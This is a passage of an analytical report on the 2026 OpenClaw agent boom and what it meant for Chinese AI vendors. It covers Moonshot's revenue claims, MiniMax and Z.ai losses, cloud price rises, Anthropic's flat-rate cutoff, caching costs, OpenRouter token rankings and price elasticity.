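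Neither report mentions OpenClaw. Other outlets made the connection in March, when they repeated the claim. On March 9, *Kimi's paying user orders surged by 80 times* (2026) attributed the 20-day record to K2.5 and Kimi Claw, and China Innovation Watch listed it among the effects of the OpenClaw boom. On March 14, *Kimi's valuation has risen to 18 billion US dollars* (2026) still described the record as revenue from "the past 20 days", almost three weeks after the first report.

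The February report gives no amounts. It seems to count both subscriptions and API sales, but it doesn't explain whether "revenue" means money received or money earned. If a customer pays for a year in advance, the company receives the whole sum at once but earns only about 5% of it in the first 20 days.

A later figure gives a rough idea of the amount. CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026), citing the Chinese outlet Jiemian, reports that Moonshot's annual recurring revenue (ARR), which projects current income over a full year, passed $100 million in early March. At $100 million a year, Moonshot would bring in about $5.5 million in 20 days.

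If both claims are true and count the same kinds of income, Moonshot's 2025 revenue was below about $5.5 million. MiniMax and Z.ai, its two closest competitors with public accounts, each earned more than ten times that. Alternatively, the 20-day total may have included advance payments that ARR spreads out or excludes. Jiemian reported that some business customers had made spending commitments and prepaid guarantees in the tens of millions of dollars to secure computing capacity. A single payment of that size would have exceeded 20 days of ordinary sales, but Jiemian did not say the payments were made in February.

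In *Moonshot AI sees overseas revenue surge as Kimi K2.5 gains traction abroad*, Cheng reports that Moonshot told investors its number of paying users worldwide had quadrupled within days of K2.5's launch, and that overseas revenue had passed domestic revenue. This growth may also reflect a low starting point, since Cheng reports that Moonshot began charging for its K2 model only in October 2025.

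Data from the payments company Stripe provide some evidence from outside Moonshot. Individual subscribers' payment orders for Kimi rose 8,280% from December to January and another 123.8% in February, or about 84 orders in January and 188 in February for every one in December. Moonshot rose from outside Stripe's top 100 to 22nd in January and ninth in February.

The percentages describe a surge from a very small base. Orders rose 84-fold in January, but K2.5 was available only for the last five days of the month, after its release on January 27. Either orders grew extraordinarily fast in those five days or growth had begun earlier, perhaps because Moonshot had only recently started to take many payments through Stripe. The data also count orders rather than revenue, and they exclude customers who didn't pay through Stripe. They support the claim that many more people began paying for Kimi,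 but don't show how many of them came for OpenClaw.

### Losses and share prices at MiniMax and Z.ai

MiniMax and Z.ai had to publish accounts because both are listed in Hong Kong. On March 2, MiniMax reported 2025 revenue of $79 million, up 159%, with over 70% from outside China. The overseas share supports the idea that Chinese AI companies can sell abroad, but OpenClaw can't have contributed much to it, since few people used the program before late January 2026.

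MiniMax's net loss for the year was $1.8 billion, far more than the $252 million it spent on research and development. *Blazing hot IPOs, an AI agent craze* (Gordon, 2026) gives an adjusted loss of $250 million. Adjusted figures usually leave out accounting charges, such as those for the rising value of shares held by early investors, so the $250 million is probably closer to what MiniMax lost from its operations. By that measure, it lost about $3.20 for every dollar of revenue.

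Z.ai's revenue rose 132% to 724 million yuan ($105 million), and its research and development spending rose 45%. It lost 4.7 billion yuan ($680 million), or about 6.5 yuan for every yuan of revenue.

The craze raised share prices much faster than it could raise revenue. In the week before March 14, MiniMax's shares rose 27.4% and Tencent's 8.9%, according to Gordon's article that day. MiniMax's shares were by then more than 600% above their offer price from earlier in the year, and the company had briefly been worth more than Baidu, whose 2025 revenue was over 230 times as large. By April 12, MiniMax's shares had fallen by about a fifth, to a little over 470% above the offer price, while Z.ai's were up more than 570% since its offering.

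Both stocks sometimes moved by more than 10% in a single session. Swings that large make the share prices a poor measure of how much OpenClaw was worth to either company, and other news also affected the prices, including MiniMax's first annual results and new models from both companies.

### Revenue after the craze

Weekly downloads of OpenClaw from npm, the main site for distributing the program, peaked at over 1.5 million in mid-March. By the end of August they had returned to their pre-boom level, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenClaw 2.0发布难阻用户流失，龙虾之父困于浪潮* (2026). Downloads include updates and automatic installations, so they don't measure the number of users, but such a large fall suggests that far fewer people were trying the program.

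The vendors' income grew over the same period. The table combines the annual results with figures from 晚点LatePost's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO*, an early September report on Moonshot's plan to list in Hong Kong. Z.ai's half-year revenue is converted at the report's exchange rate.

| Company | Revenue in 2025 | Revenue, January–June 2026 | ARR in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | $105 million | about $142 million | $1.6 billion |
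| MiniMax | $79 million | $117 million | over $800 million |

In yuan, Z.ai earned 32% more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and MiniMax earned 48% more. This contradicts Overnight AI's prediction that growth would vanish once the installation campaigns ended, although half-year totals can't show how much of the money came in during the craze.

The August figures look even better, but they are harder to interpret. An ARR of $1.6 billion means about $133 million a month, nearly as much as Z.ai earned in the previous half-year. As 晚点LatePost explains, ARR can stand for annual recurring revenue, which traditionally covers stable subscriptions, or for annual run rate, which extrapolates all recent income, including income from one-off projects, to a full year. Neither Z.ai nor MiniMax has made clear which it means. A run rate based on one very good month can be far above what a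 company goes on to earn.

Moonshot publishes no accounts, so its ARR is the main evidence available. ARR rose from $100 million in early March to $200 million in April and $300 million in June, according to *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026). Most of that growth therefore came after the peak in OpenClaw downloads. Moonshot also released a new model, Kimi K2.6, in April.

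API sales made up over 70% of Moonshot's revenue by the summer, according to *ARR 3亿美元的Kimi，为什么还在追着投资人要钱？*, a September column on TMTPost's Chinese site, 钛媒体. The column attributes the growth to foreign developers, coding and agents. That group includes OpenClaw, but also the coding tools that were already sending large amounts of traffic to Chinese models in February.

DeepSeek's results also suggest that growth had causes other than OpenClaw. The company took in about 475 million yuan in the first seven months of 2026, roughly ten times its revenue for all of 2025, according to a report by The Information that 晚点LatePost cites. DeepSeek and Z.ai both grew strongly, though neither made any of the three models that OpenClaw users called most, according to the March reports. OpenClaw's popularity may still have drawn customers to Chinese models in general, but company totals don't show how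 much growth came from that and how much from better models.

Moonshot's valuation at first rose faster than its revenue. Investors valued the company at about $4.3 billion at the end of 2025 and $18 billion in mid-March, or about 180 times its ARR. A funding round around July valued it at $35 billion, about 117 times its June ARR. Kitson (2026), in *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO*, reported in October that the latest private round had raised the valuation to around $50 billion.

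Sacra's *Moonshot AI* page puts the company's 2026 revenue at $1 billion. That would be hard to reach as a calendar-year total. Even if Moonshot had been earning $300 million a year since January, it would have made $150 million by the end of June and needed another $850 million by the end of December. The estimate is more plausible as an annualized rate after the July release of Kimi K3, which brought in many new customers at higher prices.

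Moonshot still needs outside money despite its higher revenue. It has to pay for computing before a new model earns anything, and serving the model costs more as use grows. Two days after releasing K3, the company stopped accepting new subscribers because it was running out of GPUs, the chips that run its models. The column on 钛媒体 argues that the business will sustain itself only when income from one model can pay for training the next, and that Moonshot still relied on investors to fund that training.

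Moonshot has also tried to collect money from outside hosts, which owed it nothing for serving K2.5. Under K3's licence, a company that sells access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot once its revenue and its affiliates' together exceed $20 million over 12 months. In August, Reuters reported that Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their revenue from hosting K3.

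Moonshot was aiming to list in Hong Kong in the first quarter of 2027, according to Kitson. Its prospectus should contain audited revenue for 2025, which would allow the first direct check of the 20-day claim.

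## March to May 2026: price rises, scarce capacity and limits on flat-rate plans

On March 11, 2026, five days after its engineers installed OpenClaw for free in Shenzhen, Tencent raised the prices of two of its own models more than fivefold. Alibaba and Baidu announced price increases a week later. In April, Anthropic stopped letting Claude subscribers run OpenClaw on their flat-rate plans.

### The March price rises

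| Company | Announced | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent Cloud | March 11 | HY 2.0 Instruct and HY 2.0 Think up by as much as 463%; free trials of GLM-5, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5 end |
| Alibaba Cloud | March 18 | AI computing up 5–34% and one file storage service up 30%, from April 18 |
| Baidu's cloud division | March 18 | AI computing up about 5–30%, file storage up about 30% |

The exact Tencent figure comes from *OpenClaw养成* (2026), a blog post by the Chinese programmer 程序员老奥. Caixin's *Alibaba, Tencent Hike Cloud Prices as AI Boom Drives Up Hardware Costs* (2026) puts the increase at over 400%. Alibaba Cloud's *[Notice] Price adjustment for AI compute and storage services* confirms the start date and adds that existing customers kept their old prices until they renewed.

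Alibaba and Baidu raised the price of rented hardware and storage, not of tokens. A company that rented chips to run K2.5 had to pay more, but an OpenClaw user who bought tokens paid more only if the seller passed the cost on. Tencent's changes affected such users directly, because they now had to pay for three models that had been free.

The cheapest coding plans (flat-rate plans for programmers) also disappeared. On March 20, 程序员老奥 found that Alibaba's 7.9-yuan and 39.9-yuan offers had gone within two days, leaving only a 200-yuan plan. Baidu had stopped selling its 40-yuan plan and also had only a 200-yuan plan left.

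Z.ai raised its fees, while MiniMax and DeepSeek cut theirs to attract developers, as Li reported. Moonshot did not raise its prices steeply until July, with Kimi K3.

Agents only partly caused the price rises. Cheng (2026) reports in *Cloud providers seen pushing up AI service rates* that Alibaba's model service grew faster between January and March than ever before, and that the company moved scarce computing capacity to it. But hardware had also become more expensive. Caixin cites Sinolink Securities figures showing that the price of one common type of memory chip rose 1,800% in 2025 and that of a newer type rose 500%. Amazon's cloud division raised some prices by 15% in January, before OpenClaw had spread widely.

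Cheng attributes most of OpenRouter's growth in early 2026 to OpenClaw. By the article's figures, however, weekly traffic had grown by 9.1 trillion tokens in two months, while OpenClaw used 2.5 trillion tokens a week in early March, equal to just over a quarter of that increase.

### Why a flat rate loses money on an agent

A flat-rate plan depends on most subscribers using much less than it allows. Suppose a plan costs $20 a month, and a subscriber who used the whole allowance would cost the vendor $60 in computing. A person who uses the plan only during the working week might use 15% of the allowance, which costs the vendor $9 and leaves $11. An agent that runs all day might use 90%, which costs $54, so the vendor loses $34.

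The loss on one agent therefore cancels the profit from about three human subscribers, and the plan loses money once agents make up more than 24% of its customers. The dollar costs are invented, but the 15% comes from a Hacker News commenter discussing Anthropic's change.

Another commenter objected that Claude plans already had five-hour and weekly limits, so Anthropic could simply have lowered them. In the example, the vendor would have to cut everyone's allowance by about two thirds to ensure it didn't lose money on an agent. A programmer who uses little in most weeks would then run out in a busy one.

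Estimates of the real costs vary widely. An analyst at Forrester found that his OpenClaw assistant would cost $25 to $50 a day at metered Claude prices, or $750 to $1,500 a month. His Claude Max subscription cost $100 or $200 a month, depending on the version. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) puts the cost at $1,000 to $5,000 for one day. At the average Opus price calculated earlier, even $1,000 would buy about 610 million tokens, 12 times the daily use of TMTPost's heavy user. King of Computer Media's *Banned by Anthropic for consuming 10x more tokens than average users* (2026) gives $5,000 for a subscriber paying $200 a month, which is more believable as a monthly total.

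### Anthropic's subscription change

Anthropic announced on Friday, April 3, that Claude subscriptions would no longer cover use in OpenClaw, and began enforcing the change at noon Pacific time the next day. In *Tell HN*, firloop posted the email Anthropic sent to subscribers. They could still use Claude in OpenClaw, but had to pay for "extra usage", which was metered and billed on top of the subscription. Anthropic started with OpenClaw and planned to extend the rule to all outside harnesses.

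Anthropic offered subscribers a one-time credit worth a month's fee, which they had to claim by April 17. It also offered refunds and discounts of up to 30% on extra usage bought in advance.

According to the email, outside tools put an "outsized strain" on Anthropic's systems, and the company wanted to prioritize customers using its own products. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said the subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools" (Axios, *The AI agent buffet is closed*, 2026).

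Part of the problem was caching. VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* (2026) explains that Anthropic designed its own tools to reuse as much earlier work as possible, while outside tools often reused less. In February, Willison (2026) had quoted a member of the Claude Code team as saying that the team built its whole harness around caching and treated a low rate of reuse as an incident, because a high rate allowed more generous subscription limits. Two subscribers who used the same number of tokens could therefore cost Anthropic very different amounts.

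Anthropic was short of capacity for other reasons too. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on May 6 that the company had planned for tenfold growth and seen about eightyfold, Gergely Orosz reported in *The Pulse*. That week, Anthropic announced that it was renting a data centre with over 220,000 GPUs from Elon Musk's SpaceX and xAI. It also doubled Claude Code's five-hour usage limits.

Steinberger, who by then worked for Anthropic's rival OpenAI, accused Anthropic of copying popular features into its own closed harness and then locking out open source. He and the investor Dave Morin had asked the company to reconsider but, by their account, got only a week's delay. Anthropic kept selling metered access to OpenClaw users, which fits a cost problem better than an attempt to shut out a rival. But it also exempted its own tool, Claude Code, which gave subscribers a reason to switch to it.

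The policy then changed several times:

- On April 5, Steinberger found that Anthropic was also charging extra when OpenClaw worked through Claude Code's command-line program. David (2026), in *Anthropic Is Tightening the Screws*, reproduces his test, in which one sentence mentioning OpenClaw in the instructions triggered the charge.
- By April 21, OpenClaw's documentation described this route as "allowed again", citing Anthropic staff, according to King of Computer Media.
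- In mid-May, Anthropic announced a separate monthly credit for outside tools, worth $20 to $200 depending on the plan. It would start on June 15, pay for use at metered rates and expire at the end of each month.
- On June 15, Anthropic paused that plan. Outside apps still drew on the ordinary subscription limits, according to Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan*.

The cutoff therefore lasted at most about ten weeks. In November, OpenClaw's *Anthropic* documentation still described how to use a Claude subscription through Claude Code.

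OpenClaw's developers had made some concessions to keep that route open. In April, Steinberger wrote on Hacker News that he had turned heartbeats off by default for it because they used too many tokens. He added that, despite Anthropic's public assurances, the company was still blocking parts of OpenClaw's instructions.

### Luo Fuli on OpenClaw's waste

Luo Fuli, who leads development of Xiaomi's MiMo models, published a technical explanation on X on April 5. According to Harness Guide's *Fuli Luo* (2026), she argued that OpenClaw answers a single question with several rounds of low-value tool calls, each a separate request carrying over 100,000 tokens of context. She said this is wasteful even when the context is cached, and in extreme cases can cause cache misses for other queries.

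Suppose a question requires four lookups and the context is 100,000 tokens. If the model requests the lookups one at a time, OpenClaw makes five model calls and sends 500,000 tokens. If the model requests all four in one reply, OpenClaw makes two calls and sends 200,000 tokens. At Claude Opus 4.6's input prices, the first approach costs 25 cents and the second 10 cents when everything is cached, or $2.50 and $1 when nothing is.

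A subscriber, unlike a metered customer, pays the same despite that difference, so neither the subscriber nor the harness's developers have much reason to fix the problem. Luo therefore said vendors fall into a trap when they sell cheap tokens and let any harness use them. She expected higher bills to force developers to manage context better, and she urged other model companies not to compete by selling at a loss.

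Luo also had a product to sell, since Xiaomi had launched its own MiMo Token Plan three days earlier. But her figure of 100,000 tokens per call matches the one in OpenClaw's documentation for a heartbeat with full history. Her estimate that the real cost may have been tens of times the subscription price is less certain, since the heavy user's $2,454 a month on Opus is about 12 times the price of a $200 plan.

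King of Computer Media went further than Luo, saying OpenClaw severely lacked ways to summarize or prune old conversation. OpenClaw could do both by January, although it starts summarizing late. The steps after a summary may matter more. According to finisky's *Context Management in Claude Code vs OpenClaw*, Claude Code puts the five most recently used files back into the context, while OpenClaw mainly repairs the format of the message history. OpenClaw's model may then need extra calls to reopen the files it was using.

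Shortly before Luo's post, Steinberger told users that he wouldn't fix their memory problems in the core program, the newsletter MyClaw reported. OpenClaw instead lets other developers replace the component that assembles the context. The standard version does very little, according to Lin's *Deep Comparison of Context Management & Memory Systems Across 6 Major Agents*, so users who don't install a replacement get no benefit.

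The developers reduced some of the waste themselves. One release trimmed the default size of the startup text and skill descriptions. By November, OpenClaw also kept its opening instructions fixed when it used recent Claude models through a metered account. It added any changes to them after the user's latest message, so the cached text before that point could still be reused.

### What agents demand of data centres

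A cache miss adds more computation when the context is long. K2.5 performs about 64 billion operations per token. If a call has 100,000 tokens of context and only 1,500 are new, processing the input takes about 96 trillion operations when the rest is cached and 6.4 quadrillion, or 67 times as many, when it isn't. Writing a 500-token reply adds only 32 trillion. These figures leave out the work of relating each token to earlier ones, which also grows with the context.

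Avoiding that work takes storage. Suppose the saved results take up 70 kilobytes per token, a plausible size for a model that compresses them as K2.5 does. A context of 100,000 tokens then needs 7 gigabytes, and a thousand such instances waiting for their next call need 7 terabytes. If the vendor runs out of room, it has to delete some customers' saved results, and their next calls cost the full amount. One wasteful program can therefore cause cache misses for other customers. The extra storage also became more expensive as memory prices rose.

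Vendors therefore keep saved results only briefly. According to teaching slides from UT Austin, OpenAI usually keeps them for five to ten minutes of idle time but does not guarantee this. In an example from the same slides, one agent run using Claude cost $22.97 with caching and would have cost $130.68 without it.

Agents also create uneven load. An agent sends its next request as soon as a tool finishes, so it can make dozens of large calls in a few minutes and then do nothing until the next heartbeat. Jobs that many people schedule for seven in the morning all arrive at once. The vendor needs enough hardware for the busiest periods. Anthropic had already tightened its limits at peak times before April.

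Agent tasks that can wait, such as sorting mail, are easier to serve because they can run at three in the morning on hardware that might otherwise be idle. But a plan with the same limits at all hours gives users no reason to schedule them then.

### Where OpenClaw users went

Before April, a Claude subscription could be cheaper than K2.5 for heavy OpenClaw users. TMTPost's heavy user would have paid $342 a month for K2.5 at metered prices, compared with $200 for the largest Max plan. The plan's limits probably allowed that much use, since khalilgao1337 used more than six times as many tokens a month on Claude and OpenAI plans combined. Once Anthropic required metered payment, K2.5 became much cheaper than Claude.

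Anthropic's email prompted the Forrester analyst to move his assistant to K2.5. He also considered running a model at home, but Apple's Mac Studio with 256 gigabytes of memory had a wait of about five months, and the graphics cards he could use had only 24 gigabytes each.

In late March, Hugging Face's *Liberate your OpenClaw* (2026) recommended running either Z.ai's GLM-5 on a hosted service or a small model from Alibaba's Qwen series on a computer with 32 gigabytes of memory. Hugging Face sells hosted access, so it stood to gain from the first suggestion. 程序员老奥, who had missed the cheap Chinese plans, switched to free models on a service run by OpenCode. The model with the highest limit allowed a million tokens a day, which he estimated was enough for about 20 rounds of ordinary conversation or three to five of programming.

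After Anthropic announced its credit plan in May, some Claude users replying to a Claude Code manager on X said they were moving to Codex, made by another American company, OpenAI, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). OpenAI was offering new business customers two free months of Codex.

OpenRouter's totals are consistent with some users moving to metered access. OpenClaw's traffic there rose from about 650 billion tokens a day in late March, based on the analysts' peak share of 20%, to 822 billion in early April. But traffic was already growing before the cutoff, and both figures include the use of Claude models through OpenRouter. The Next Web reported over 135,000 running OpenClaw instances in early April but did not separate those that relied on Claude subscriptions.

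Chinese models had led on OpenRouter since early March, before the cutoff, so it can't have caused their lead. At most, it gave people who still had Claude subscriptions a reason to switch, as other users already had.

### Higher prices and the Chinese price advantage

K2.5 would still have been cheap after a moderate price rise. If Moonshot had raised its prices by 34%, Alibaba's largest increase, the heavy user's daily bill would have risen from $11.40 to $15.28, and Opus would still have cost more than five times as much. An increase as large as Tencent's 463% would have raised the bill to $64, about twice the cost of GPT-5.2.

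Competition from outside hosts and other models made such large increases hard to sustain. According to Li, industry executives warned that token buyers are not loyal and that very low prices can't last. In June, Tencent halved its price for MiniMax's M3 model, as 智通财经's *Tencent Cloud* (2026) reported.

Chinese vendors also kept selling flat-rate plans, despite Luo's warning. Tencent Cloud advertised an upcoming plan that would cover K2.5, GLM-5 and M2.5 and support OpenClaw. In November, OpenClaw's documentation listed subscription options from MiniMax, Z.ai and Alibaba's Qwen. On the developer forum for Google's coding tool Antigravity, a subscriber complained that Google was blocking OpenClaw users and wrote that Kimi and MiniMax were advertising their compatibility with OpenClaw (*Please stop banning paid Antigravity subscribers for using OpenClaw (Error 403)*).

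In the spring, scarce capacity probably helped Chinese model companies more than it hurt them. It let cloud providers charge for models they had been giving away, and it led Anthropic to temporarily withdraw an offer that had undercut K2.5 for the heaviest users. The Chinese models' price advantage shrank more when Moonshot released a stronger model, Kimi K3, which cost the same per token as Claude Sonnet 4.5 had in January.

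## May to December 2026: Chinese models keep the lead while OpenClaw's share shrinks

In the week of November 16–22, 2026, the Chinese models in OpenRouter's top nine handled 111 trillion tokens, nearly six times as many as the American models in the top nine. OpenClaw's share of the platform's traffic had fallen to about 1% by early December. Customers were buying far more tokens than in January at a much lower average price, and their total spending had stopped growing.

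### The lapse in April

The table continues the weekly totals from March, in trillions of tokens. As before, the national totals cover only models near the top of the ranking.

| Week | Chinese models | American models | All models on OpenRouter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 30–April 5 | 12.96 | 3.03 | 27 |
| April 6–12 | 5.83 | 4.07 | – |
| April 13–19 | 4.44 | 4.91 | 20.6 |
| September 7–13 | 61.2 | 21.8 | 127 |
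| November 9–15 | 119.1 | about 14.8 | 194 |
| November 16–22 | 111.2 | 19.2 | 210 |

The first row comes from Yang, and the third from the crypto news site Coinlive. The September and late November rows come from Yicai Global, a Chinese financial news service. The other two rows are calculated from the weekly changes that Coinlive and Yicai Global reported.

The Chinese models' lead that began in March lasted about six weeks. Their total fell by two thirds in the two weeks after its peak, and American models moved ahead in the week of April 13.

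A free model accounts for much of both the peak and the fall. *Chinese AI models take top six spots in global usage rankings* (2026), published by China's trade-promotion council, CCPIT, reports that the free version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Plus led the peak week with 4.6 trillion tokens. A preview version came third with 1.64 trillion. Two weeks later, neither was among the four Chinese models in the top nine.

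The two Qwen versions used 6.24 trillion tokens in the peak week, and OpenRouter's total fell by 6.4 trillion over the two weeks. Most of the Qwen traffic seems to have left the platform instead of moving to other models. That would be expected if a free offer had ended, but neither report gives a cause.

Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro also lost most of its early traffic, dropping from 3.96 trillion tokens in the last week of March to about 0.6 trillion in the week of April 6. Anthropic stopped covering OpenClaw under its subscriptions on April 4, just before the Chinese total fell sharply, so any OpenClaw users who moved to Chinese models were too few to prevent the fall.

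Chinese models regained the lead in the week of April 27. Yicai Global counted their 20th straight week in the lead in mid-September and their 30th in the week ending November 22, both consistent with that start date.

### A lead that rests on DeepSeek

In March, so much traffic went to unlisted models that the ranking didn't show whether Chinese models led across all of OpenRouter. But in the week of November 16, the listed Chinese models used more than the 98.8 trillion tokens used by all other models on the platform combined, so Chinese models would have led even if every unlisted model had been American.

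An American model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, still came first in the week of September 7, with 18.2 trillion tokens, or 83% of the American total, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. Tencent's Hy4 preview followed with 16.8 trillion tokens and Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash with 11.9 trillion. OpenAI had cut Luna's prices by 80% at the end of July, as Tunguz reported, so Luna was also competing on price.

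By late November, DeepSeek's models held the top two places. V4.1-Flash-1017 used 65 trillion tokens in one week, 31% of the platform's traffic, and the earlier V4.1-Flash used 15.4 trillion, according to Yicai Global. GLM-5.3-Flash came third with 12.2 trillion, and Tencent's new Hy4 flash came fourth with 10.2 trillion. Without DeepSeek's two models, the Chinese lead would have been 1.6 to 1 instead of 5.8 to 1.

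Free offers continued to affect token totals after April. The consultancy Sinolytics attributes a weekly jump of about 150% in token volume to free versions of Tencent's Hy3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, an American model.

Some accounts date the Chinese rise too late. Minevich (2026) wrote in *The AI ‘death zone’ is here* that Chinese models took all of the top five places for the first time in July, but they had held the top six in the week of March 30. Asplund wrote that Chinese models grew from a small fraction of OpenRouter's use in March to more than half by the summer, but by Codesota's vendor count they already had 52% in the four weeks to mid-April.

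### OpenClaw falls to ninth place

In early December, OpenRouter showed a total of 10.5 trillion tokens for OpenClaw and ranked it ninth among apps for the day. The total has no date range, but it almost certainly covers a month, because an all-time total would be much higher. OpenClaw had already used 9.16 trillion tokens by the March reports, and at April's rate of 822 billion a day it would have used another 10 trillion in under two weeks. The ten models listed below the total add up to 8.5 trillion, and OpenRouter states that the list covers the trailing 30 days.

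OpenClaw's monthly total of 10.5 trillion tokens averages 350 billion a day. OpenRouter handled about 30 trillion a day in late November, so OpenClaw's share was about 1.2%, compared with 13% in the second week of February and 21% in early April.

Most of the decline in OpenClaw's share came from growth elsewhere on OpenRouter. Between early April and early December, OpenClaw's daily traffic fell by 57%, while OpenRouter's total daily traffic grew more than sevenfold. In early December, OpenClaw was still using slightly more tokens than in late February, when it was the largest app on the platform.

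OpenClaw's traffic was therefore too small to explain the Chinese lead in the autumn. Even if Chinese models had handled all of it, it would have made up only about 2% of the listed Chinese total. The share was smaller still for DeepSeek's leading model, V4.1-Flash-1017, which received 1.54 trillion tokens from OpenClaw users in a month while handling 65 trillion a week from all apps.

The models that OpenClaw users called most had changed completely since March:

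| Model | Vendor | Tokens in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Step 5 Preview | StepFun | 3.03 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | DeepSeek | 1.54 trillion |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | MiniMax | 1.41 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 965 billion |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Z.ai | 523 billion |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | NVIDIA | 347 billion |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | DeepSeek | 216 billion |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0423 | DeepSeek | 187 billion |
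| GLM 5.3 | Z.ai | 164 billion |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | 125 billion |

The eight Chinese models accounted for 77% of OpenClaw's tokens. StepFun and MiniMax, whose models ranked second and third in March, still ranked high with new models. Moonshot, which had ranked first, was no longer in the ranking.

### Kimi after K2.5

Kimi K2.5 led OpenRouter's overall ranking in early February, but by the week of April 13 no Kimi model was in the top nine. Moonshot then released K2.6 in April, K3 in July and K3.1 Pro in October. In early December, no Kimi model received more than 125 billion tokens a month from OpenClaw users on OpenRouter, or 1.2% of the program's traffic.

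Price is the most likely reason. K3's list prices were five times K2.5's. If K3's cached rate was a tenth of its input rate, TMTPost's heavy user would have paid $49 a day for K3, compared with $11.40 for K2.5 in January.

Meanwhile, other Chinese vendors were offering much cheaper models than K2.5. Yicai Global put DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash at about 0.6 cents per million tokens of cached input in September, compared with 10 cents for K2.5. The heavy user's 39.6 million cached tokens would have cost 24 cents a day on V4.1-Flash and $3.96 on K2.5, which gave anyone who had chosen Kimi to save money good reason to switch.

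Moonshot could lose those users and still grow. Its annual recurring revenue tripled between March and June, before K3 came out. In September, Yicai Global reported that Moonshot was one of only two Chinese developers in the top ten for capability. It was selling a stronger model at close to American prices, while DeepSeek and StepFun took over the price-sensitive traffic that K2.5 had once attracted.

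### Tokens, prices and spending

EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) compares the week of January 5 with the week of November 16. Paid tokens rose 44-fold, but spending rose only 7.6-fold because the average price per token fell 83%. These figures exclude free models and customers who used their own vendor keys.

The average price can fall without any vendor cutting its prices. Suppose half of all tokens cost $5 per million and half cost 20 cents, for an average of $2.60. If the cheaper tokens' share rises to 90%, the average falls 74%, to 68 cents.

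Much of the fall on OpenRouter probably came from such switching. overfeed.news' *OpenRouter price changes* (2026) recorded the list prices of 421 paid models every day from August 22 to November 19, and 76% of them never changed. Of the 732 changes it found, 97% were to open-weight models, which competing hosts can sell. About four in ten changes returned a model to an earlier price.

OpenRouter summarizes the relation between price and use as an elasticity, which measures how strongly token use rises as the price falls. It was 5.5 in the second quarter, 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth, up to November 16. If the elasticity is constant, the standard formulas are:

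change in tokens = (new price ÷ old price)^(−elasticity)

change in spending = (new price ÷ old price)^(1 − elasticity)

The table applies them to a price that falls by half.

| Elasticity | Tokens multiply by | Spending multiplies by |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 45 | 23 |
| 1.6 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 1.2 | 2.3 | 1.15 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

When token prices fall, customers' total spending stays the same if the elasticity is 1 and falls if it is below 1. The same formulas give an elasticity of about 2.2 for the change from January to November.

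The most recent comparison was weaker. Paid tokens rose 39% from one four-week period to the next, while spending growth rounded to zero, so the average price must have fallen by about 28%. That gives an elasticity of almost exactly 1.

Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, cites OpenRouter's own post on these data, in which the company asks whether the "Jevons paradox" still holds. The paradox is named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in the nineteenth century that more efficient steam engines increased Britain's total use of coal. Kedrosky is right that growth in spending had fallen to zero, but also describes the price elasticity of demand as approaching zero. If it were zero, customers would buy no extra tokens when the price fell, but they had just bought 39% more.

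The second-quarter elasticity of 5.5 is a poor measure of the effect of price, because it also includes growth from new users, agents and better models. The response that Demirer and colleagues measured when single providers cut their prices corresponds to an elasticity just above 1. Some of the tokens those providers gained came from competitors, so a general fall in prices should have a smaller effect on the whole platform.

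The calculation also gives high results when prices hardly move. If the average price falls 6% while tokens rise 40% for other reasons, the calculated elasticity is 5.4. YipitData, which tracks both large companies' cloud purchases and OpenRouter, found that effective token prices had fallen only 6% between January and the end of May. The later drop in elasticity to 1.2 may therefore largely reflect prices falling quickly enough to make the measure meaningful, rather than customers losing interest in cheap tokens.

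### What price cuts mean for vendors

An elasticity near 1 is a problem for companies that sell cheap tokens, because price cuts raise their computing costs without raising revenue. Most Chinese model developers had gross margins between 20% and 40%, according to a UBS survey reported by Yicai Global in September. Suppose a vendor sells 100 million tokens at $1 per million and spends 70 cents per million to serve them. It takes in $100 and keeps $30, a 30% margin. If it cuts the price by 28% and sells 39% more tokens, it still takes in about $100, but its serving costs rise to $97 and it keeps only $3.

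To keep its $30, the vendor would have to cut its cost per token by 28% too. Better chips, smaller models and more caching can help. A single vendor can also do better than the average by taking customers from competitors, but competitors can cut their prices as well.

High token volume can bring in little revenue, as DeepSeek's traffic shows. Yicai Global reported that about 90% of V4.1-Flash's tokens were cached input. If V4.1-Flash-1017 had the same cached share and cached-input price, its 58.5 trillion cached tokens in the week of November 16 would have cost customers about $350,000. Sinolytics gives an output price of 28 cents per million tokens for the older V4 Flash. At that price, the other 6.5 trillion tokens would have cost $1.8 million, bringing the total to about $2.2 million.

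Customers were probably spending around $50 million a week across OpenRouter. Asplund estimated that OpenRouter's annualized revenue was $19 million at the end of 2025, and a 7.6-fold rise would bring it to about $144 million. At a fee of 5.5%, that implies $2.6 billion a year in customer spending. By this rough calculation, the model with 31% of the tokens accounted for less than 5% of the spending, and outside hosts may have received part of that.

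### Regular use and where the money went

Supporters of the Chinese models think the traffic reflects a lasting change in how companies work. Xiong Wei, an internet analyst at UBS Securities, told Yicai that some of the world's leading technology companies had begun to consider Chinese open models for their workflows, and that the trend sped up in May and June. Developers of the open-source project Xiaobei said Chinese models could already handle most application work, so only complex tasks justified paying tens of times more.

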